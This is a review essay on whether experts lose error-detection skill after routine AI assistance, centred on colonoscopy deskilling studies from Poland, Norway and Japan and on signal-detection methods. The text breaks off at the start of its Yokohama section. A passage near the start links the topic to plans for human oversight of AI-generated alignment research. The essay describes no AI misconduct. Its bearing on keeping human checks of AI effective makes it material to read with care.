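# How fast experts lose error-detection skill after routine AI assistance

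## Error-detection skill and how its loss is measured

Many experts now look for faults with software that points them out, for example by drawing a box around a suspicious growth on a doctor's screen or showing a warning beside a line of a programmer's code. The software often helps. In randomised trials that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with such software found more breast cancers and more precancerous bowel growths than doctors without it. It is less clear whether experts who work this way every day for months get worse at finding faults alone and, if so, how soon.

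How fast experts lose this skill matters because they may be the only check left when the software is down or wrong. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and some plans would have AI systems do much of this research while people check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors that human reviewers miss, so such plans need reviewers who keep their error-detection skill through years of working with AI.

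### The terms

Error-detection skill is the ability to notice a fault, lesion or mistake in what one is inspecting. It is separate from the skill of producing the work. A good proofreader may write badly, and good novelists overlook missing words in their own drafts. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. A writer who uses a spellchecker may hand in clean pages, but those pages do not show how many mistakes she would catch without it.

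Deskilling is a fall in a person's unaided performance below its earlier level after they have used an aid. For example, a driver who once knew a city's streets may start using satellite navigation and later get lost without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term never-skilling for cases where the person never had the skill, such as a driver who learned with satellite navigation and never knew the streets. Experiments on students learning something new mostly concern never-skilling, so they are weak evidence about experts.

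Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, with or without AI. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that trainees tested after a year had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure is very uncertain (anywhere from 25% to 92%). According to Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, decay tends to be worse for tasks that demand thought than for physical ones. They also point out that an expert using AI might not notice the decay, because she is still doing the job. A radiologist with an AI assistant still reads scans every day, and reads them well, which hides the loss of the skills she no longer practices.

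Automation bias is following a machine's wrong suggestion, or missing what it fails to flag, while the machine is in use. For example, a driver shows automation bias if he follows his navigation device into a closed road, past a sign he could have read. With the device off, he would read the sign. Macnamara and colleagues likewise distinguish automation bias, which ends when the automation is removed, from skill loss, which remains. The two can still be connected. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), each act of deferring to the machine may be sensible, but repeated deference wears the skill away.

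Skill reallocation is practising a task less because a tool does it, and attending to other tasks instead. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet adds columns more slowly by hand than she did twenty years ago, and spends the time she saves on odd-looking invoices. *Ontological deskilling* recounts a similar hope among advocates of medical AI, that it will free doctors for harder reasoning and for patients. Critics reply that skills weaken when people delegate them. Both can be true of the same doctor, because reallocation does not stop the old skill from fading. Whether the trade was a good one depends on whether anyone will need that skill again.

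### Bainbridge's argument

The worry long predates modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out its classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the jobs nobody knew how to automate, above all watching the system and taking over when it fails.

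Those jobs need skills that the automation stops the operator from practising. Physical control gets clumsy without use. Knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through use and feedback, and it becomes harder to recall when it is used less often. So a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

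After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where little happens. Companies also ask operators to judge whether an automatic system is doing its job well, even though they installed it because it does that job better than the operators. Bainbridge thought the plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She recommended a period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

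Bainbridge's argument includes no measurement of how quickly a monitoring operator's skill declines. It also fits some AI tools better than others. Bainbridge's operator stops controlling the plant altogether, but a doctor whose software draws boxes on the screen still looks at every image. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether that looking is enough practice or whether the software takes over the searching that maintained the skill.

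*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much checking practice to pay for. In the simulations, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker keeps its people in practice, and they catch 75.0% of errors when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, people and machine together catch 99.3% of errors, the organisation stops routine practice, and its people catch 21.5% when the checker first fails. These results depend on the assumption that human skill adds less when the checker is better. The reverse may hold for some tools, because their output needs an expert to interpret it.

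### Discrimination and criterion

A person can find fewer faults because they have become worse at telling faults from non-faults, which is a loss of skill, or because they now need more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two changes.

Suppose a reviewer inspects 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones. She reports 80 of the faulty items (hits) and 20 of the sound ones (false alarms). Under signal detection theory, each item gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups are for her, and so how well she can tell faulty items from sound ones. Her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she reports an item.

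The usual measure of discrimination is d′, read "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An 80% hit rate gives 0.84 and a 20% false-alarm rate gives −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. A d′ of zero would mean she could not tell faulty items from sound ones.

Now suppose she becomes more reluctant to report anything, perhaps because colleagues have complained about her false alarms. If her criterion rises by a third of a standard deviation, her hits fall to about 69% and her false alarms to about 12%. The two positions are now 0.51 and −1.17, and d′ is still about 1.68. She finds eleven fewer faults in every hundred but is as good as before at telling them from sound items, so a drop in detections does not by itself show a loss of skill.

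A second reviewer's detection rate might also drop from 80% to 69%, while her false alarms rise from 20% to 31%. Her d′ falls to about 0.99, so she has become worse at the job. A manager who counts only the faults found would see the same decline in both reviewers. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about studies of attention, where researchers have for decades treated a falling detection rate as a falling ability to detect. False alarms help separate the two explanations because they rise when discrimination weakens and fall when the criterion gets stricter. If there were almost none to begin with, they can barely fall, and the explanations become hard to separate.

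Factory quality-control staff often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, this is usually because they become less willing to report faults (a criterion shift), so remedies for failing perception would not help. Expert readers of mammograms show a related effect when disease is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they detected at 50% prevalence. False positives also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Real prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of such criterion shifts. An AI that removes most faults before a person sees the work would make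 the remaining ones rarer, and could make reviewers less willing to report faults without any loss of skill.

A missed cancer harms the patient whether the reader's criterion has shifted or their discrimination has declined, but the remedies differ. A criterion can move on instruction, while discrimination takes practice to rebuild. In Gan and Gan's model, the out-of-practice organisation catches 21.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% as soon as it tolerates a 20% rate. The increase comes from flagging more items, without any relearning.

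Much of the evidence on experts and AI lacks the numbers for this calculation. The standard measure in colonoscopy, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. It leaves out false alarms, and no one knows how many adenomas were present.

Researchers can measure error detection by planting known mistakes in otherwise verified material and counting how many of them reviewers catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientific reviewers, working without AI, found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in manuscripts. Such tests measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and they have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives d′, a measure of how well a reviewer tells the two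 apart, with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half the errors from one who catches nine in ten, but not to detect a slow decline. Calculating d′ also requires assuming that the evidence from faulty and from sound items is equally spread out, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider particularly doubtful.

### Three study designs

The simplest study measures unaided performance before the AI arrives and again after people have used it for a while. The 2025 Polish colonoscopy finding, the only direct evidence of deskilling among doctors that Sánchez's review found, came from this kind of comparison. Such a study can document a decline among experienced people doing their real work, but it cannot establish the cause. Patients may differ between the two periods, workloads may grow, and people may put in less effort on cases where they have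 no AI help. Suppose a team's unaided hit rate falls from 80% to 74% in the year after the tool arrives. If a similar team without the tool slipped to 77% over the same year, half of the first team's fall had nothing to do with AI, but a before-and-after study of that team alone would not show this.

Other researchers run withdrawal studies, in which people use the AI and then work without it. Comparing performance with the tool to performance just after its removal does not measure deskilling. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this gap the tool-removal cost and stresses that it measures what the tool contributes at that moment. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults with the AI and 75% without it has lost no skill if she caught 75% before she ever used it. A withdrawal study therefore needs an unaided test from before the AI. Adding a later unaided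 test makes the study much stronger, because a person who has just lost a familiar tool may perform worse for a day and then recover. Repeated tests after withdrawal can show whether the skill comes back, which a single before-and-after pair cannot.

A randomised comparison assigns people at random to work with or without the AI, then tests both groups unaided on new cases. This balances talent between the groups, and seasons and workloads affect both, so a gap at the end suggests that the AI caused it. Long trials with working experts are hard to run because few employers want to deny half their staff a useful tool. Gan and Gan suggest giving the tool to every team in random order, so that teams still waiting can be compared with teams that already have it. They also suggest randomising extra training to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline.

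Even in a randomised trial, a lower score after practice with AI doesn't by itself show deskilling. Trattner gives the example of a trial that compares people who practised with AI against people who practised alone. Suppose the AI group later catches 74% of planted errors and the other group 80%. If both groups caught 70% at the start, the AI group improved, but by less than the other group. If both caught 80% at the start, the AI group got worse, and only in this case is the gap deskilling.

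## The 2025 Polish colonoscopy study

The Polish study compared how often doctors found growths in the bowel during colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist pushes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while watching the bowel wall on a screen. She is mostly looking for polyps, which are small growths on the wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over years, and she can usually remove an adenoma as soon as she sees it.

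A doctor gets no sign when she misses a polyp, so a poor doctor can believe that she is excellent. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* describes a 1997 study in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row. Doctors missed 24% of all adenomas, and individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%.

Hospitals therefore track each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR). *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (2014) covers 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors, whose ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth by ADR had about half the risk of later bowel cancer of those whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk. By that estimate, patients of a doctor whose ADR is six points lower have about a 20% higher risk.

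In Poland, improvement in a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) was linked to fewer later cancers only among doctors who started with lower rates. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* follows 485,615 patients of 789 doctors in the Polish screening programme. Among doctors who started below 26%, those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years among their patients, compared with 40.7 for those who did not. Above 26%, improvement made no visible difference to cancer rates. Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that ADR probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

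ADR also depends heavily on who the patients are. The minimum ADR is 25% under European standards and, since 2024, 35% under American ones, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (2026) gives a median of 61.3% for doctors in the Dutch programme, which screens people with a stool test first. Dutch doctors therefore examine people who are much likelier to have an adenoma, so their higher ADR doesn't mean they are more than twice as skilled as Polish doctors. When ADR falls at a clinic, either the doctors or the patients may have changed.

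### How the researchers set it up

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish clinics that were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the clinics introduced ENDO-AID, a computer-aided detection (CADe) system from the camera manufacturer Olympus that marks suspected polyps on the screen. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it.

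ACCEPT concerns people who come for routine screening. Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or follow-up, because the automatic switch affected their examinations too. They compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from roughly the three months after, all between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. They left out doctors who did not work in both periods, and the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

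That left 19 endoscopists (16 physicians and three surgeons), each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, counted from graduation.

This is a before-and-after comparison with no clinic that went without the AI. The randomisation in ACCEPT does not make up for the missing comparison clinic. It helped decide whether a patient in the later period had a colonoscopy with or without AI, but it did not determine whether a patient came in the earlier or later period. Margaret Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomised (Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

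### What they found

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089), or about a fifth of the earlier rate.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
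| After AI, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |
| After AI, all | 1,382 | 331 | 24.0% |

Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one (a median of 59 against 62), and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men (45.4% against 38.0%), who have more adenomas, so the two differences roughly cancel. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group, sex and alarm symptoms such as weight loss or bleeding, and estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The measured differences between patients therefore do not explain the fall.

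The fall was very uneven across the clinics. The counts in the article give these rates for unaided colonoscopies:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

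If each clinic had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 190 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Clinic 3 accounts for about 23 of that 45-patient shortfall, and Clinic 1 for another 13. Without Clinic 3, the rate still falls, from 24.7% to 20.2%, but the interval around the difference includes zero. Dropping the most extreme clinic after seeing the results is a harsh test of any finding. "AI lowered detection at four clinics" nevertheless overstates the result, because the fall was large at one clinic, moderate at another, and could easily be noise at the other two.

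The effect also varied among doctors. Most found adenomas less often after AI was introduced, but four found them more often. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. The statistical model allows doctors to have different detection rates but uses a single figure for the effect of AI on all of them. With effects this uneven and only 19 doctors, the uncertainty about how AI affects endoscopists in general is wider than the published interval.

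Changes in individual doctors' detection rates mean very little, because the average doctor contributed only 42 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 34 after. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% will have a measured rate at least seven points away from it about a third of the time in a sample of 42. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset, but he still called the study's result "certainly a signal".

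### What did not clearly change

Budzyń and colleagues also counted adenomas. Doctors found an average of 0.54 per colonoscopy before and 0.43 after, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.071). The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and closer to becoming cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

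Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection fails for the plain count of adenomas, which fell by a fifth, the same proportion as ADR, and misses significance only because it is a noisier measure. The objection has more force for advanced adenomas, since those matter most to patients. But doctors found only about 50 of them before and 40 after, and the confidence interval extends 0.03 either side of zero, about half the average, so it does not rule out a drop of a fifth.

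The average number of adenomas doctors found in patients with at least one gets less attention but seems more informative. It was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If doctors had become less likely to notice each adenoma, they would have missed some in patients who had several, and the average should have dropped towards one. The nearly unchanged average fits better with a later group in which more patients had no adenomas, or with some examinations going badly throughout while the rest went as before. The margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so a modest drop remains possible.

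### Other reasons for the fall

On 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme until that December. The National Health Fund took over the financing of screening colonoscopies from 2022, according to Medexpress' *changes in screening for colorectal cancer*. Clinics filled the freed slots with people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic. Budzyń and colleagues name this as a possible confounder.

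Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, could have lowered detection. This is plausible, since tired or hurried doctors find less, but the figures exaggerate the change in workload because they cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. The doctors had presumably been doing screening colonoscopies as well, and those stopped. Part of the increase may therefore be diagnostic patients taking appointments that screening patients used to fill.

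The four clinics also contributed nearly equal numbers of colonoscopies from before the AI (197, 198, 199 and 201), although their pre-AI periods ranged from about 11 to 14 weeks. That would be quite a coincidence if these were all the eligible patients. If each clinic instead contributed a fixed number of about 200, some of the apparent growth in volume comes from how the researchers collected the records.

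The waiting list may instead have affected the results by changing the mix of patients, since people who had waited for a slot could have had less urgent complaints or different histories from those the clinics saw in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the records contained, and the records did not give the reason for the examination for 35.1% of the earlier patients and 39.8% of the later ones. ADR fell in all five categories of patient, including the one with no recorded reason, but none of those falls was statistically significant on its own. Sánchez lists seasonal variation as a further possibility, since the earlier period was in autumn and the later one in winter.

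Data on withdrawal time would help to separate the possible explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor takes to draw the camera back, which is when she does most of her looking, and longer withdrawals find more adenomas. If withdrawals had become shorter, the obvious explanations would be a crowded schedule or doctors taking less care. If they had stayed the same length, a change in the patients or in the doctors' ability to spot polyps would be more likely.

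The researchers also mention regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high detection rate over a few months probably owes some of it to luck, so its rate will tend to be more ordinary in the next few months. Clinics 1 and 3 fit this pattern, since they started highest and fell furthest. But clinics that started low should have risen, and Clinics 2 and 4 fell too. Regression to the mean can explain much of the difference between the clinics, but it does little to explain why all four declined, unless they were all lucky that autumn. A longer record from before the AI was introduced would have shown whether they were.

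### The rate with the AI on

The colonoscopies done with AI in the later months are the best check on all this, because the same doctors performed them at the same clinics, on patients from the same waiting lists. Their ADR was 25.3%. CADe usually raises ADR. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. If the doctors' unaided skill were the only thing that had changed, their ADR with AI should have been above the old 28.4%, but it was three points lower.

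Bhuta describes two ways that polyps get missed. Either the doctor fails to notice a polyp on the screen, or that part of the bowel wall never comes properly into view because it lies behind a fold or is not clean. The software helps with noticing. A doctor who has become worse at noticing still gets the software's boxes on AI days, so her decline should appear mainly on days without AI. A shortfall on both kinds of day suggests that the patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were moving faster or exposing the bowel wall less carefully. Working with AI could itself make doctors expose the wall less carefully, but that is a different effect from becoming worse at noticing polyps.

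A rough estimate of any lost skill is possible if the doctors performed as well as ever on AI days. The 25.3% would then be what their old skill would have achieved on these patients plus whatever the software added. If the software added nothing, old skill alone would have given 25.3%, and the actual 22.4% without AI leaves about three points to attribute to lost skill. A three-month trial of a different system at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit, with an ADR of 40.1% with the system and 41.8% without it. But if the software raised ADR by about a fifth, as Budzyń and colleagues cite from a trial of this same device, old skill alone would have given about 21%, leaving no loss to explain.

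On these assumptions, lost skill accounts for at most half of the six points, and possibly none. The three-point gap between days with and without AI could itself be due to chance. The estimate does not hold if the doctors had also become worse on AI days, which the study cannot rule out. Still, the six-point figure is best read as an upper limit on the loss of skill at noticing, and the true loss is probably well below it.

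### The authors' explanation

Budzyń and colleagues think that continuous use of AI leads people to over-rely on it, so that they become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This differs from skill decay through lack of practice. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, the doctors never stopped practising, and they did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without AI. If AI did harm their unaided work, a change in attention or habits is a much more likely cause than a lack of practice, and it might also be quicker to reverse.

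Osmani doubted that a clinician with over 27 years of experience could truly lose skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had simply changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues rely on a similar intuition to defend their short window, arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons other than AI. That may be right, but if experts' skill is that stable, it is more surprising that an intermittent prompt on a screen could wear it down so fast.

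The Polish study cites an eye-tracking experiment by Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, as evidence of over-reliance. Twenty-one people, 10 novices and 11 with experience, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software had wrongly marked something in them. Each participant watched the set twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes on screen and once without, wearing glasses that recorded eye movements.

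With the boxes on, participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres per video, about 6.5% less than the 249 without them. In the videos without polyps, the reduction was about 11%. Troya and colleagues suggest that viewers kept their gaze still while they waited for a box to appear. The software marked a polyp after a median of 1.16 seconds, but people took about 2.9 seconds with or without its help. Both novices and experienced viewers detected 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but the median number of false alarms was six with the boxes and four without. Viewers were therefore slightly worse at telling polyps from normal tissue with the software on.

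This is decent evidence that people look around less while the AI is working. It is little evidence about the Polish result, because Troya and colleagues did not measure anyone's gaze after long use of the AI. The Polish claim is that doctors look less carefully on days when they know the AI is off, which would require the habit of waiting for the AI to persist on those days. It might, particularly in doctors who switch from day to day, but the eye-tracking study did not test this. Participants also found nearly all the polyps, so the study was unlikely to detect an increase in misses.

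It would also be useful to know how many harmless polyps the Polish doctors removed. If they removed fewer of these in the later period, as well as fewer adenomas, that would suggest they had become choosier about what to remove, perhaps because they had come to expect the AI to draw a box around anything important. A reminder might be enough to undo this shift in criterion.

### The dispute in the journal

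Early reactions largely accepted the finding. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* quotes the journal's own commentary, in which Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In the article that quotes Bhuta, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the fall, and its presence at several clinics and among most doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior".

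In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in Rotterdam and Delft, which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They accept that the fall in detection is real but call it skill reallocation. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading, for instance through practice without AI.

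This study gives little support to the reallocation explanation, though reallocation is a reasonable prediction about what good AI could do for doctors. The study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention. If they had been exposing more of the bowel wall, they should have found more adenomas when the software was also helping to spot them, but they found fewer than before it was introduced. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is about the only result that fits reallocation, and it would also fit several of the other explanations.

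In another letter, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov treat the eye-tracking result as a warning. They argue that doctors with AI look for the software's markings instead of for polyps, and that trainees who learn this way might never develop the search pattern of the best endoscopists. They are also concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas and do not count towards ADR in the Polish study. If doctors using AI learn to wait for the software to mark a growth, the growths it handles badly would harm patients most.

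Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious in their reply than two of them had been in the press. They described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for high-quality clinical studies to test whether the effect is real. They agreed that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to spot, and that the effect on less experienced doctors needs proper trials. Studies from Norway and Japan have since followed doctors through the introduction of AI and found no lasting loss.

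### Did earlier trials overstate the benefit of AI?

When the study came out, co-author Yuichi Mori raised the possibility that the trials that made CADe popular may overstate its benefit, and the reply to the letters repeats the point. Those trials compare colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it, and treat the unaided ones as ordinary care. But if regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided group performs below ordinary care, and the AI looks better than it is. In the later period of the Polish study, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI seems to help. But the same clinics had a detection rate of 28.4% before they introduced AI, and compared with that, AI seems to have lowered detection. The reply adds that many observational studies, unlike the randomised trials, have found no benefit from AI.

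The idea is coherent. If AI helped only because it had made the unaided doctors worse, then comparisons with doctors from before the AI should show no gain, and many observational studies do find none. But other things could produce the same pattern, such as doctors paying more attention to the AI's boxes during a trial than in routine practice. The idea also assumes that AI use caused the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is disputed. If a change in the patients caused it instead, then 22.4% was the right baseline for those months and the AI's modest benefit was real.

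Zhou points out that the hypothesis is hard to support without checking each trial's design to see whether the doctors in the unaided group had worked with AI before. Checking this requires only the records of completed trials. Deskilling cannot have inflated AI's advantage in a trial whose unaided doctors had never used AI. If the advantage is as large in those trials as in the others, deskilling did not create it.

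## Colonoscopy studies from Norway and Japan that found no lasting loss

Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided detection in Poland while the doctors were still using AI on about half of their patients. Researchers in Norway instead gave endoscopists AI for a while, took it away completely, and then measured their performance.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics in Bergen between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The target was at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, and the total was 5,013. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The software was GI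 Genius, a CADe system sold by Medtronic.

The researchers hypothesized that detection would rise with the AI and stay higher after they removed it, because the doctors would have learned from it.

The Norwegian researchers used PDR-5 instead of the adenoma detection rate. PDR-5, which Norway's national colonoscopy register records, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The doctor judges the size by eye against an instrument of known width, without waiting for a laboratory report. But PDR-5 leaves out adenomas smaller than 5 mm and counts some harmless polyps.

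| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The only clear change was a rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Some of that rise may come from harmless polyps, since CADe increases their removal by roughly 11% to 39%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review.

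The inexperienced doctors probably improved only while the AI was on. Their 36.3% after its removal looks as if they kept about half of their gain, but the three who had the lowest rates at the start did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, so the better detectors count for more in that average. The group found polyps in 173 of the 476 patients in that phase, and would have found them in about 170 if every doctor had gone back to their own starting rate.

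A hidden loss of skill is still possible. The inexperienced doctors' first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage of a career may improve with practice alone, so those who did not improve may have lost some skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise this "time effect", but they also cite earlier Norwegian work in which trainees' detection stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies, which makes a hidden loss less likely.

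### What the Norwegian result rules out

The experienced doctors matter most here. For them the gap was shorter, a little under ten months, and their rate fell by about one point. A change that is not statistically significant can still be real, so we also need to know which sizes of loss the data can rule out.

For the experienced group, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly five percentage points to a rise of nearly three. A loss as large as the Polish one, about a fifth of the original rate, would have been a fall of six points. With this many colonoscopies, the trial had roughly a 90% chance of detecting such a loss if it had lasted through the whole final phase. A large and lasting loss among these six doctors is therefore unlikely.

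The Norwegian trial does not rule out a small loss. Once the days with AI on are taken into account, lost skill could explain perhaps three points of the fall in the Polish figures. The Norwegian trial would have missed a fall that size about two times in three.

The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. This interval and the Norwegian one overlap from 0.76 to 0.89. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between two such estimates about 7% of the time. Both results are fairly consistent with AI cutting experienced doctors' odds of a detection by a fifth.

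Detection rates fell for three of the experienced doctors, from 36.1% to 28.5%, from 28.6% to 25.1% and from 11.6% to 9.4%. They rose for the other three, from 14.3% to 27.7%, from 29.4% to 31.3% and from 37.3% to 38.3%. The largest change, the near-doubling, is based on 13 detections in 47 colonoscopies. The 7.6-point fall is better supported, with more than 200 colonoscopies in each period, but on its own it could still be due to chance. Six doctors are too few to show whether AI harms some experts and not others.

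In the last phase, fewer of the experienced doctors' patients also came for follow-up after earlier polyps (8.0% against 11.4%). Doctors find polyps in these patients about twice as often as in those who come with symptoms, so this change alone would lower the rate by about half a point, which is part of the one-point fall.

The result is limited because Pedersen and colleagues, like the Polish researchers, had no comparison group that never used AI. Their measure, PDR-5, also leaves out adenomas under 5 mm. In Poland the rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so much of the fall there may have been in small growths. Norwegian doctors could have become worse at spotting those without any effect on PDR-5.

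The third weakness is that the experienced doctors may never have relied on the software, which did not improve their detection. The researchers suggest that older, more practised endoscopists may be unenthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore the alerts are unlikely to become dependent on them. On the other hand, these six doctors each did about 180 AI-assisted colonoscopies, against an average of 39 per doctor in the Polish data (which leave out some early and screening procedures). If a few dozen assisted examinations were enough to make experts worse at searching in Poland, it is odd that 180 had so little effect in Bergen.

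### Three years in Yokohama

The longest study was done at one hospital in Yokohama, Japan. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put CADe in half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023 and spread patients evenly between rooms with and without it. Yuichi Mori co-wrote this study as well as the Polish and Norwegian ones, so the three results do not come from competing research groups.

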